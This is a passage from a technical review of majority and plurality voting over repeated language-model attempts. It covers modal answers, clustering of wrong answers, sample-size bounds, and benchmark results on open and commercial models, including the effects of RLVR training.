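As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the plurality converges to the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often to that question. The modal answer to the first question is correct, although 70% of attempts are wrong. The modal answer to the second question is wrong, although a single attempt is more likely to be correct than on the first.

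Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call plurality voting a "mode amplifier". They prove that the chance of returning anything other than the modal answer shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, whether the modal answer is right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses the same q of 0.3 to explain the favorable case, but it also states that accuracy improves steadily as attempts are added, which is false for the second question.

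On hard problems, the most common answer is often wrong. Li and Long collected nine attempts at each problem in MATH-500. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On most of these problems, the correct answer never appeared. For both models, it appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of all problems. Li and Long capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

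Raising q can make the vote less accurate, because the most common wrong answer may gain even more probability. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this with Power Sampling, a method that raises the probability of each complete response to a power and rescales, making likely responses even likelier. Suppose three responses reach the correct answer by different routes, each with probability 0.1, one response with probability 0.2 reaches a wrong answer, and hundreds of rare responses with assorted answers make up the rest. Squaring and rescaling raises the correct answer's total from 0.30 to about 0.43, but raises the wrong answer's from 0.20 to about 0.57. A large vote is then almost certain to be wrong, even though a single attempt is more likely to be right than before. In the paper's experiments, which used the fourth power, Power Sampling lowered the accuracy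 of self-consistency in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

### Two meanings of correlated errors

"Correlated errors" can mean that attempts fail on the same questions, which the correctness correlation ρ measures. It can also mean that failed attempts give the same wrong answer. The *collision rate*, the probability that two wrong attempts at a question agree, measures this.

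Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimates it by counting matching pairs. If n attempts at a question are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the estimate is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose three of eight attempts at a problem are correct. If the five wrong attempts give 40, 40, 35, 45 and 10, only the two 40s match, so C = (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the correct answer wins by three votes to two. If the wrong attempts give 40 four times and 45 once, C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and 40 wins by four votes to three. The right-or-wrong scores are the same in both cases, so they contribute identically to any estimate of ρ. Calculating C requires at least two wrong attempts, so its average over a benchmark leaves out the questions a model nearly always gets right.

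A strict majority vote depends only on how many attempts are correct, so the collision rate doesn't affect its accuracy. Over a set of questions, that accuracy follows from the distribution of q, which ρ partly describes. The accuracy of a plurality vote depends on both the distribution of q and the collision rate. Suppose a model has q = 0.4 on every question, so that ρ = 0. If its wrong answers scatter widely, a large plurality vote gets every question right. If they divide as on the second question above, where the collision rate is 0.72, the vote gets every question wrong.

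The collision rate doesn't always determine which answer is most likely. The true collision rate c on one question is the sum of the squared shares of the wrong answers among all wrong attempts. The largest share is between c and √c. If q is the probability of a correct attempt, the correct answer is therefore the most likely one when √c is below q/(1−q), and a wrong answer is the most likely one when c is above q/(1−q). For q = 0.3, the correct answer wins a large vote if c is below 0.18 and loses if c is above 0.43. Between those values, it can win or lose. With c = 0.2, for example, there may be five wrong answers with probability 0.14 each, and the correct answer wins. Or one wrong answer may have probability 0.313, with the others too rare to matter, and the correct answer loses.

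In Althoubi's measurements of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, the average collision rate, or how often two wrong answers to a question match, was 0.10 to 0.38 on open-ended mathematics and 0.59 to 0.65 on multiple-choice questions. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the options, the rate would be 0.33 with four options and 0.11 with ten. The models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions therefore cluster far more than the limited number of options requires.

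This clustering can occur even when attempts are independent, if the model tends to favor particular wrong answers on each question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers these preferences could explain. They estimated the preferences from some batches of attempts, used them to simulate independent votes, and compared the result with a batch they had held back. For five openly available models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 59–78% on the AIME mathematics competition. The GPT-4.1 batches came from an older public dataset that does not record the sampling settings. If the model's preferences varied between batches, that variation would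 be more than enough to explain the remainder.

### What right-or-wrong scores can still establish

A correct answer with more than half of the votes also wins a plurality vote, so, as Liu notes, lower limits on majority accuracy also apply to plurality, while upper limits do not. Liu's two-attempt condition for three votes to beat one therefore guarantees a gain under plurality too. But accuracy may not fall under plurality where the majority formula predicts that it will. As votes are added, the accuracy of the borderline model, with q = 0.45 on its harder half, approaches 50% under a strict majority, but it would approach 100% under plurality if the wrong answers were scattered.

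Gui and colleagues prove that majority accuracy, counting a tie as half right, is the tightest possible lower limit on plurality accuracy. Merging two wrong answers into one would combine their votes, which could only hurt the correct answer. The worst case is therefore that all the wrong attempts agree, which makes plurality and majority voting the same. The best case is that they all differ, so two correct votes are enough to win. In their example, a vote uses nine attempts drawn at random from 20 stored attempts, eight of which are correct. Its accuracy is 20.5% if all 12 wrong attempts agree and 97.8% if all 12 differ.

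Real answers fall between these extremes. With nine votes, plurality voting was more accurate than strict majority voting by a median of 5.8 points across 104 combinations of model and task.

The lower limit also assumes that the program counting votes treats all correct answers as the same. If five of nine attempts are correct but three write 0.5 and two write 1/2, a program that compares text splits them, and four matching wrong answers win. Extraction can also fail. On MATH-500, Gui and colleagues compared two ways of processing the same outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Voting was right 54.9% of the time with a mathematical checker that parsed each output. With a rule that kept only the last boxed expression, 36.5% of the outputs had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.4%.

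Majority voting should exclude unusable outputs. Counting them as one shared wrong answer creates a large block of matching votes. In an older collection where 23% of the outputs were unusable, counting them this way changed accuracy by up to 49 points.

### How quickly the vote settles

How many attempts it takes to find the modal answer depends mainly on the probabilities of the two most common answers, p₁ and p₂. The argument follows the lead of the modal answer over the second. Let D be the number of votes for the second answer minus the number for the modal one. Each attempt raises D by 1 with probability p₂, lowers it by 1 with probability p₁, and otherwise leaves it alone. The modal answer can lose to the second only if D ends at 0 or above. For any number t greater than 1, t^D is then at least 1, so the chance of this cannot exceed the average of t^D. After x independent attempts,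 that average is

$$\left(1-p_1-p_2+p_2t+\frac{p_1}{t}\right)^x$$

The smallest value comes from t = √(p₁/p₂), which makes the last two terms add up to 2√(p₁p₂). The bracket becomes 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)², and since 1 − m is never more than e^(−m),

$$\Pr(\text{second answer ties or wins})\le e^{-x(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2}$$

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give this rate for the whole vote and call m = (√p₁ − √p₂)² the *margin*. When the modal answer is correct, a vote over x attempts is wrong with probability at most about e^(−mx). When the modal answer is wrong, the vote is right with probability at most about e^(−mx).

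The word "about" allows for the other wrong answers. Adding a limit for each one multiplies the total by the number of wrong answers, which could be enormous if the answer can be any whole number. Feng and colleagues therefore group the rarest answers into one, as long as their combined probability stays below p₂. The vote on the grouped answers is never more accurate than the real one, so the limit still holds with far fewer answers. The remaining factor matters for small votes, but its effect on the rate fades as x grows.

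To keep the error below 5%, we need about ln(20)/m attempts, where ln(20) is about 3.

| Probabilities of the top two answers | Margin m | Attempts for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.05 | 0.105 | 29 |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.0023 | about 1,300 |

The correct answer has the same probability in both rows, but the narrow margin needs about 45 times as many attempts. These figures leave out the factor for other wrong answers. The first question in the opening table has 14 other wrong answers, and including the factor raises the number of attempts from 29 to 54. The formula also overestimates the number of attempts needed when there is only one serious competitor. For the second row, a normal approximation to the difference in votes suggests that about 600 attempts would be enough.

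An earlier formula, in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), gives 2 ln(1/δ)/(p₁−p₂)² as the number of attempts needed to reach an error of δ, or 96 for the wide margin and 2,400 for the narrow one. The rule in *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) stops sampling once the leading answer is secure. It needs roughly 2(p₁+p₂)/(p₁−p₂)² × ln(1/δ) attempts, or 34 and 1,300. In all three formulas, when the top two answers are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

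Feng and colleagues checked the rate with 100 stored answers per question from three models. The correlation between the margin and the measured speed of decay ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 in four combinations of model and benchmark. Because they drew the votes from the stored answers, their experiments test the formula but not whether fresh attempts are independent.

### From exponential decay to a power law

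When the model's most common answer to a question is correct, the vote's error on that question falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average error over a benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. With x attempts, the vote has mostly settled questions whose margin is well above 1/x, so the remaining error comes from questions with margins of about 1/x or less. The average error is therefore roughly the share of such questions in the benchmark.

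The margin is the square of the gap between √p₁ and √p₂, so a margin below 1/x means a gap below 1/√x. If gaps near zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of questions with such a gap is proportional to 1/√x, and so is the average error. Quadrupling the number of attempts, x, therefore only halves the average error.

If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, for example, the average of e^(−mx) is about 35% at 25 attempts, 18% at 100 and 9% at 400. For a single question with a gap of 0.2, e^(−mx) falls from 37% to 2% and then to about one in ten million.

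Feng and colleagues prove the 1/√x law for two broad families of invented question sets. In a third family, which has few questions with narrow margins, the error falls faster but still as a power of x. The law describes only questions whose modal answer is correct. Over a whole benchmark, the error approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is wrong, which more votes cannot reduce.

The same averaging occurs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem is correct with probability q, the chance that all k fail is (1−q)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential fall on each of 128 math problems for the Pythia family of models, while the average over the problems followed a power law. They prove that the average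 failure rate falls as k^(−b) if the density of questions near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. A power law for pass@k therefore depends on the questions the model almost never solves, while one for voting depends on the questions where two answers are almost equally common, which may include ones with a high q.

### Why the answer format matters

Feng and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B's error on GSM8K's word problems fell steadily as they added votes, while Qwen2.5-32B's error on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions often rose at some points and fell at others. They suggest that wrong answers to free-response questions spread over many values, while those to multiple-choice questions concentrate on a few options and more often outvote the correct one. Their main comparison can't show whether the question format caused the difference, because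 the model and the subject also differ.

The arithmetic supports their explanation. With four options, the correct answer cannot be the most likely one if q is below one quarter, because at least one of the other three must then have a probability above one quarter. A free-response question has no such minimum, and the correct answer can win with q = 0.1 if every wrong answer is rarer. Even when the correct answer is the most likely one, its margin tends to be narrower with four options. With q = 0.3 and the other three options at 0.233 each, the margin is (√0.3 − √0.233)² ≈ 0.004, about 25 times smaller than with 14 wrong answers at 0.05 each.

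If a single attempt at a question is correct with probability q, voting over ever more attempts raises accuracy from q to 1 when the most common answer is correct and lowers it from q to 0 when that answer is wrong. The losses are largest where the correct answer is common but comes second, as it did on Chen and colleagues' hard fact-checking claim. On MATH-500, a free-response benchmark, losses can be small even though the most common answer is wrong on many problems. For example, gpt-4.1-mini never gave the correct answer in nine attempts on about 22% of the problems, so voting had little accuracy to lose on those.

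Adding votes can also raise accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Gui and colleagues calculated the effect of going from 9 votes to 17. On SuperGPQA, where questions have up to ten options, accuracy rose by 0.19 to 0.56 points for all four model settings. On 14 other multiple-choice collections, with at least three options per question, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 3.33.

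## Does voting improve the reasoning of recent models?

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy on a benchmark while lowering its accuracy on most of the questions, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Most other recent measurements show an average gain from voting, from almost nothing to about 14 points.

### Most questions can get worse while the average rises

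Bahuguna sampled at least 64 attempts at each question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Neither is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). For each question, the study compared the accuracy of one attempt with that of a plurality vote over 64.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one attempt | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
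| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and, before analyzing the other 151, predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of those. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

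The shape of P_N(q), the accuracy of a vote over N attempts, explains how both results can be true. For one attempt it is a straight line, because the accuracy is q. As N grows, the line bends into an S and approaches a step from 0 to 1. A question below the step loses at most q, which is often small, while a question above it gains up to 1−q, which can be large. For example, if 60% of questions have q = 0.2 and the other 40% have q = 0.6, a single attempt is right 36% of the time. A majority vote over 63 attempts is almost never right on the first group and right about 95% of the time on the second, so voting raises average accuracy to 38% even though it lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions.

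With four options and a plurality rule, voting helps on a question when q, the probability that a single answer is correct, is above a threshold between 1/4 and 1/2. The threshold depends on how the wrong votes are split among the other options. Voting can therefore lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 percentage points and raise it by at most 75, and the largest changes Bahuguna observed are close to these limits.

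With many votes, average accuracy rises if the most common answer is correct on a share of questions larger than the model's per-attempt accuracy. If that share is below one half, voting lowers accuracy on most questions, or leaves it at zero where the model never gets the question right. Qwen's most common answer was right on 73 of the 198 questions (36.9%), which is above its per-attempt accuracy of 34.2% but below one half.

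The share of harmed questions is a poor measure of how much harm voting does, because a question that falls from 2% to zero counts the same as one that falls from 47%. The share also depends partly on luck, because most questions had exactly 64 attempts, enough for only one vote over 64. When two answers were nearly tied, chance could decide whether the question counted as helped or harmed. Llama's single attempts were also barely better than random guessing, which would score 25%.

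The counts imply a substantial correctness correlation. The variance of Qwen's success rate across questions was 25.5 times what it would have been if every question had been equally hard, and Llama's was 17.1 times. Setting these ratios equal to 1 + 63ρ gives a ρ of about 0.39 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama. Under the beta-binomial model, a strict majority vote would lower average accuracy because p is below one half for both Qwen and Llama. Plurality voting raised it because the correct answer could win with fewer than half the votes.

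### Agreement and entropy did not show when to vote

If a program could identify, with little compute, the questions on which voting lowers accuracy, it could take a single attempt on those and vote on the rest. Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are too high because they rely on the same attempts to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna estimates the realistic room for improvement over one attempt at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

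The first signal was agreement. The program drew eight attempts, returned the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, against 36.9% and 31.3% for always voting over 64. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better. The design makes a large improvement unlikely, because a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer when six of eight attempts agree, and neither branch returns a single attempt. The rule used fewer attempts, but it could not avoid a wrong answer when that answer was the most common one.

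Agreement was also a weak sign of correctness. When at least three quarters of all attempts agreed, the most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better when fewer than half of its attempts agreed, at 30.4%. Bahuguna does not propose a mechanism for this result.

The second signal was entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A low value means the model was confident. The program averaged the entropy over four attempts. If the average was low enough, it returned their most common answer; otherwise, it voted over 64 attempts. On the 151 questions with the necessary data, Qwen scored 31.84% with this method, 31.82% with one attempt and 31.79% with 64 votes. Llama scored 30.5% with this method, about the same as with 64 votes.

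Bahuguna traced this failure to the averaging. A typical attempt was about 600 tokens long and only one of those tokens was the answer, so the average reflected how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna therefore also measured confidence at the answer token itself. Even in attempts that disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen answer odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. Across the whole benchmark, correct attempts were slightly more likely than wrong ones to be very confident. But Bahuguna detected no such difference between correct and wrong attempts at the same question, which are the attempts a vote has to choose among.

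### The same model with reasoning on and off

Bahuguna tried to include reasoning models but could not afford the long outputs they needed on pay-per-token services. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reached a limit of 4,096 tokens without producing an answer. Althoubi ran models with downloadable weights and allowed up to 32,768 tokens.

The main comparison uses Qwen3, which has a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off. The weights, training data and prompt stay the same, so only the reasoning mode can explain a difference between the two settings. Althoubi tested the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, with eight attempts at each of 1,171 questions. Four more models, from the Olmo and Gemma families, bring the study to 74,944 attempts. (Althoubi's count of eight models treats each Qwen3 model as two, with reasoning on and off.)

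Each cell in the table gives the figure with reasoning off, then with reasoning on. The collision rate is the chance that two wrong attempts at the same question give the same answer.

| Benchmark | Collision rate, 8B | Collision rate, 32B | Questions with fewer than half right, 8B | Questions with fewer than half right, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
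| AIME (competition math) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC (competition math) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The collision rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. But the comparisons involve only two models, so they are not fully independent, and four of the ten differences were too uncertain on their own to rule out zero. Reasoning also leaves fewer wrong answers, so the averages with and without it cover different questions. When Althoubi used only questions on which both settings produced at least two wrong attempts, the rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had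 enough such questions.

Althoubi also counted the different answers each setting produced. On MATH-500, reasoning cut the number for the smaller model from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence that errors cluster, because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer different answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

A wrong answer can most easily win the vote on questions where fewer than half of the attempts are right, and reasoning also cut the average share of such questions from 0.369 to 0.136. Although reasoning made wrong answers more likely to agree, it left far fewer questions on which that agreement could decide the vote.

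### Why the gain looked three times smaller

Going from one attempt to eight on MATH-500 raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. The smaller gain for the reasoning models does not by itself show that clustered errors made voting much less useful.

The reasoning models had less left to gain, however. They were right on 94.8% to 96.4% of single attempts, so at most 3.6 to 5.2 points remained. The others started at 84.4% to 90.2%, which left 9.8 to 15.6 points. Althoubi divided each model's gain by the accuracy still available to it:

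$$\text{share of missing accuracy recovered}=\frac{\text{accuracy with 8 votes}-\text{accuracy with 1}}{1-\text{accuracy with 1}}$$

The averages were 0.250 with reasoning and 0.249 without. The smaller Qwen3 model had similar results. Voting cut its errors by 32% with reasoning off (accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.4%) and by 31% with reasoning on (94.8% to 96.4%).

The two averages match so closely partly by coincidence, since individual models ranged from 17% to 32%. Over the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models recovered more, 16% against 9%. On AIME, voting raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 9.2 points, against 4.7 for the other models. Without reasoning, the Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their attempts right on about 80% of the AIME questions, and voting seldom produces the right answer to such questions. Reasoning raised q on many of them, which put more questions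 in the range where voting helps.

Althoubi also looked for direct evidence that clustered errors hurt the vote, using questions on which some attempts, but fewer than half, were right. Voting found the correct answer on 9.8% of these questions with reasoning models and 14.4% with the other models. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few questions to rule out chance.

### Weighting votes by confidence

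Perhaps votes should count for more when the model is more confident. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes like this on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. Six used a single signal, such as the length of the response or the probability of the answer, and the seventh combined all six.

No weighted vote improved significantly on a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five improvements were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

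Answers to which the 8B Qwen3 gave a high answer-token probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but such answers were more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A weighting rule tuned on one setting could therefore reduce accuracy in the other.

Bahuguna could not find why agreement fails, and Althoubi attributes the failure to clustered errors. A reasoning mode cannot have caused Bahuguna's result, because neither of Bahuguna's models has one. But even with reasoning off, Qwen3's wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond matched more than 60% of the time.

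### Gains on open models

Voting still gives small models large gains on free-response mathematics. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) measured the accuracy of three sizes of Qwen2.5 with one attempt and with a vote over 16 attempts. The last column applies Althoubi's formula to the published accuracies.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | 16 votes | Gain (points) | Share of missing accuracy recovered |
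|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1% | 80.9% | 10.8 | 36% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 44.1% | 55.8% | 11.7 | 21% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.4% | 89.0% | 4.6 | 29% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 55.7% | 69.3% | 13.6 | 31% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.1% | 93.4% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 67.9% | 74.4% | 6.5 | 20% |

The largest model gained the least on both benchmarks, but it recovered a similar share of its errors to the others on GSM8K.

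Yang, Sun and Ma, who showed in their work on Power Sampling that concentrating a model's probability can harm voting, also reported results for ordinary voting over eight attempts. They used three newer models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and harder benchmarks. Each cell gives accuracy with one attempt and with eight.

| Benchmark | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
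| BigCodeBench (programming) | 17.5% → 24.4% | 34.4% → 36.6% | 29.1% → 33.4% |
| LiveAoPSBench (olympiad-level math) | 21.5% → 34.1% | 59.2% → 64.7% | 44.2% → 50.2% |
| PHYSICS (university physics) | 18.9% → 23.9% | 69.4% → 72.9% | 36.0% → 43.2% |

Scores rose in all nine settings, by 2.2 to 12.7 points. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so for code the method chose a response that resembled the others instead of counting answers.

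These gains amount to between 3% and 16% of the missing accuracy, a smaller share than on GSM8K and MATH-500. Bahuguna's two models recovered about 4% and 6% on GPQA-Diamond. A likely reason is that on a hard benchmark the most common answer is correct on fewer of the questions a model gets wrong.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often the correct answer is missing from all of a model's attempts. Three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters each made 16 attempts at each of 150 recent competition problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time (95% interval: 32% to 56%). In the other cases, choosing differently among the 16 answers could not have helped.

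Ma and Zhang then drew eight more attempts from the same model and replaced the vote's answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. A threshold of five or six produced few changes, and seven or eight produced none. Where the vote was wrong, the new attempts usually failed to agree on any answer. Most attempts at these problems were wrong, but often in different ways. Having the model write programs and running them was more useful. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

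### Very small models

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and with weights stored in 4 bits. A plurality vote over five sampled attempts beat one greedy answer by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, voting lowered the average by 3 points.

That loss comes from very few problems. Voting corrected 8 of 200 answers and turned 14 correct ones wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Because the baseline used greedy decoding, some of the new errors may also come from sampling at temperature 0.7 rather than from voting.

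In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the winner had no more than two of the five votes. With so few votes, the winner may not be the answer the model would give most often over many samples. Yang, Li and colleagues did not test votes with more than five answers.

### Commercial models

There is less evidence on the strongest commercial models. In January 2026, Deep Mehta tested four of them on 100 GSM8K problems for *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026).

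| Model | One attempt | 5 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

The results are too uncertain to support Deep Mehta's conclusion that the effect of voting depends on the model and that Claude does better without it. Only GPT-5.2's gain with five votes was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.031), and the study made eight such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. For Claude's decline, p was 0.581.

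The scores also suggest a problem with the measurement. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with one attempt, on a benchmark where Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 90%. Deep Mehta limited responses to 1,024 tokens and took the last number if a response had no recognizable final answer, so an intermediate number from an unfinished solution could have been graded as the answer. Claude's 74.3% is also impossible with exactly 100 graded problems, which suggests that some results were missing.

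Deep Mehta attributes Claude's decline to "overthinking", in which generating several reasoning paths makes the model doubt correct answers. But the model samples each path separately, so generating more paths cannot change any one of them. Mehta also measures how often the answer from a reasoning path differs from the answer the model gives without reasoning. The average should not depend on the number of paths, but for Claude it was 0.27 with one path, 0.89 with five and 0.66 with twenty, so something other than the number of votes evidently changed between the runs.

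Aman Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, used more data and found smaller effects. The models worked as agents, taking several steps and using tools to search for and read documents. Each model answered 200 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. A vote over three runs raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Single runs were right 72% to 82% of the time, which left room for larger gains.

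Aman Mehta argues that an early wrong step commits an agent to a wrong path, and that the same step tends to recur. On 61% of the questions that Claude got wrong, its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. For Llama, which gained most, the figure was 25%. Some of these repeated errors came from the grading, which voting cannot fix. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the reference, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

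Agreement was more useful for deciding when to trust an answer. When all three runs agreed, Llama, Claude and GPT-5 were right 87% to 88% of the time, but all three agreed on only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini was right 73.4% of the time when its runs agreed, barely better than its single-run accuracy. Bahuguna's method could not use agreement to withhold answers, because it had to answer every question.

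Loo also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy on HotpotQA rose by only 0.4 points with 20 attempts. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose up to about ten attempts and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo tested the model on only 250 questions and again did not count votes, so the drop does not show that a simple vote would have become less accurate.

### Training that narrows the spread of answers

Many recent models get their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's final answers, and training makes the responses that pass more likely. Several studies have found that RLVR also makes a model's attempts more alike.

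The most direct evidence on voting comes from *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which grouped 256 responses per question by final answer. After RLVR, the entropy of the answers fell at every level of difficulty for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B, including on questions that the original model almost never solved, where the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

Other studies measured variety in the reasoning or in the set of solutions:

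- *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counted the different approaches in 16 solutions to a math problem. Every RLVR version of Qwen2.5-3B covered fewer approaches than the original, including versions trained with methods meant to preserve variety.
- *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found less variety in wording, logic and meaning after training Qwen2.5-7B with two common algorithms.
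- *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used tasks with several correct solutions. After training, eight attempts found fewer additional correct solutions beyond the first, at all three model sizes, even in some cases where the chance of finding at least one had risen.

These three results do not by themselves show that voting gains less, because whether attempts use the same approach does not determine whether they reach the same answer.

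How RLVR affects voting depends on which answer the training favors. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR helps when the model's dominant answer to a question is correct and hurts when the correct answer is in the minority. The same is true of voting. Suppose a model's success probability q is 0.7 on two of every three questions and 0.3 on the third, where a wrong answer is the most common. One attempt is right 57% of the time, and a very large vote 67%. If training moves these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, one attempt is right 65% of the time, but a very large vote still gets 67%. The correctness correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.79, and the most that voting can add falls from 10 points to less than 2 because a single attempt now captures most of the gain.

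RLVR can also make a model lose correct answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of it trained at length with RLVR. On a leg-counting task, the trained version solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and the original 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the original solved 40% of the questions at least once and the trained version 30%. This loss matters for methods that can identify a correct answer when it appears. It matters much less for voting, where an answer that appears a few times in a thousand attempts wins only if every other answer is rarer.

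Althoubi's comparison, which used the same weights with reasoning on and off, shows that a long chain of reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often. Because the weights were the same, it does not measure this effect of training.

### Where voting helped, did nothing or harmed

Several of these conclusions rest on small models. The finding that voting lowers accuracy on most hard science questions comes from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, one of which scored close to chance. Excluding Deep Mehta's doubtful measurements, the only average loss from simple vote counting is in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The evidence on RLVR comes mostly from models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Althoubi's comparison stops at 32 billion. Large commercial models have mostly shown small gains, on easy benchmarks or few questions, and these measurements do not show whether such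 models gain more on problems that are hard for them.

| Condition | Effect of voting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Free-response math, small models, 44–90% right in one attempt | Helped: 3 to 14 points with 16 votes | *Sample More, Reflect Less* |
| Hard math, physics and code, models of 4–9 billion parameters | Helped: 2 to 13 points with 8 votes | Yang, Sun and Ma |
| Competition math (AIME), models that reason at length | Helped: 9 points with 8 votes | Althoubi |
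| Agents that repeat the same wrong steps | Little or nothing: 0.1 to 2 points with 3 votes | Aman Mehta |
| About 98% right in one attempt | Little or nothing: at most 1.6 points | Loo; Deep Mehta |
| Hard four-option questions where a wrong answer is the most common | Harmed those questions, while the average rose 3 to 4 points | Bahuguna |
| Half-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, on MATH-500 | Possibly harmed: 3 points below one greedy answer, within chance | Yang, Li and colleagues |

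## Can attempts be made less correlated without making them worse?

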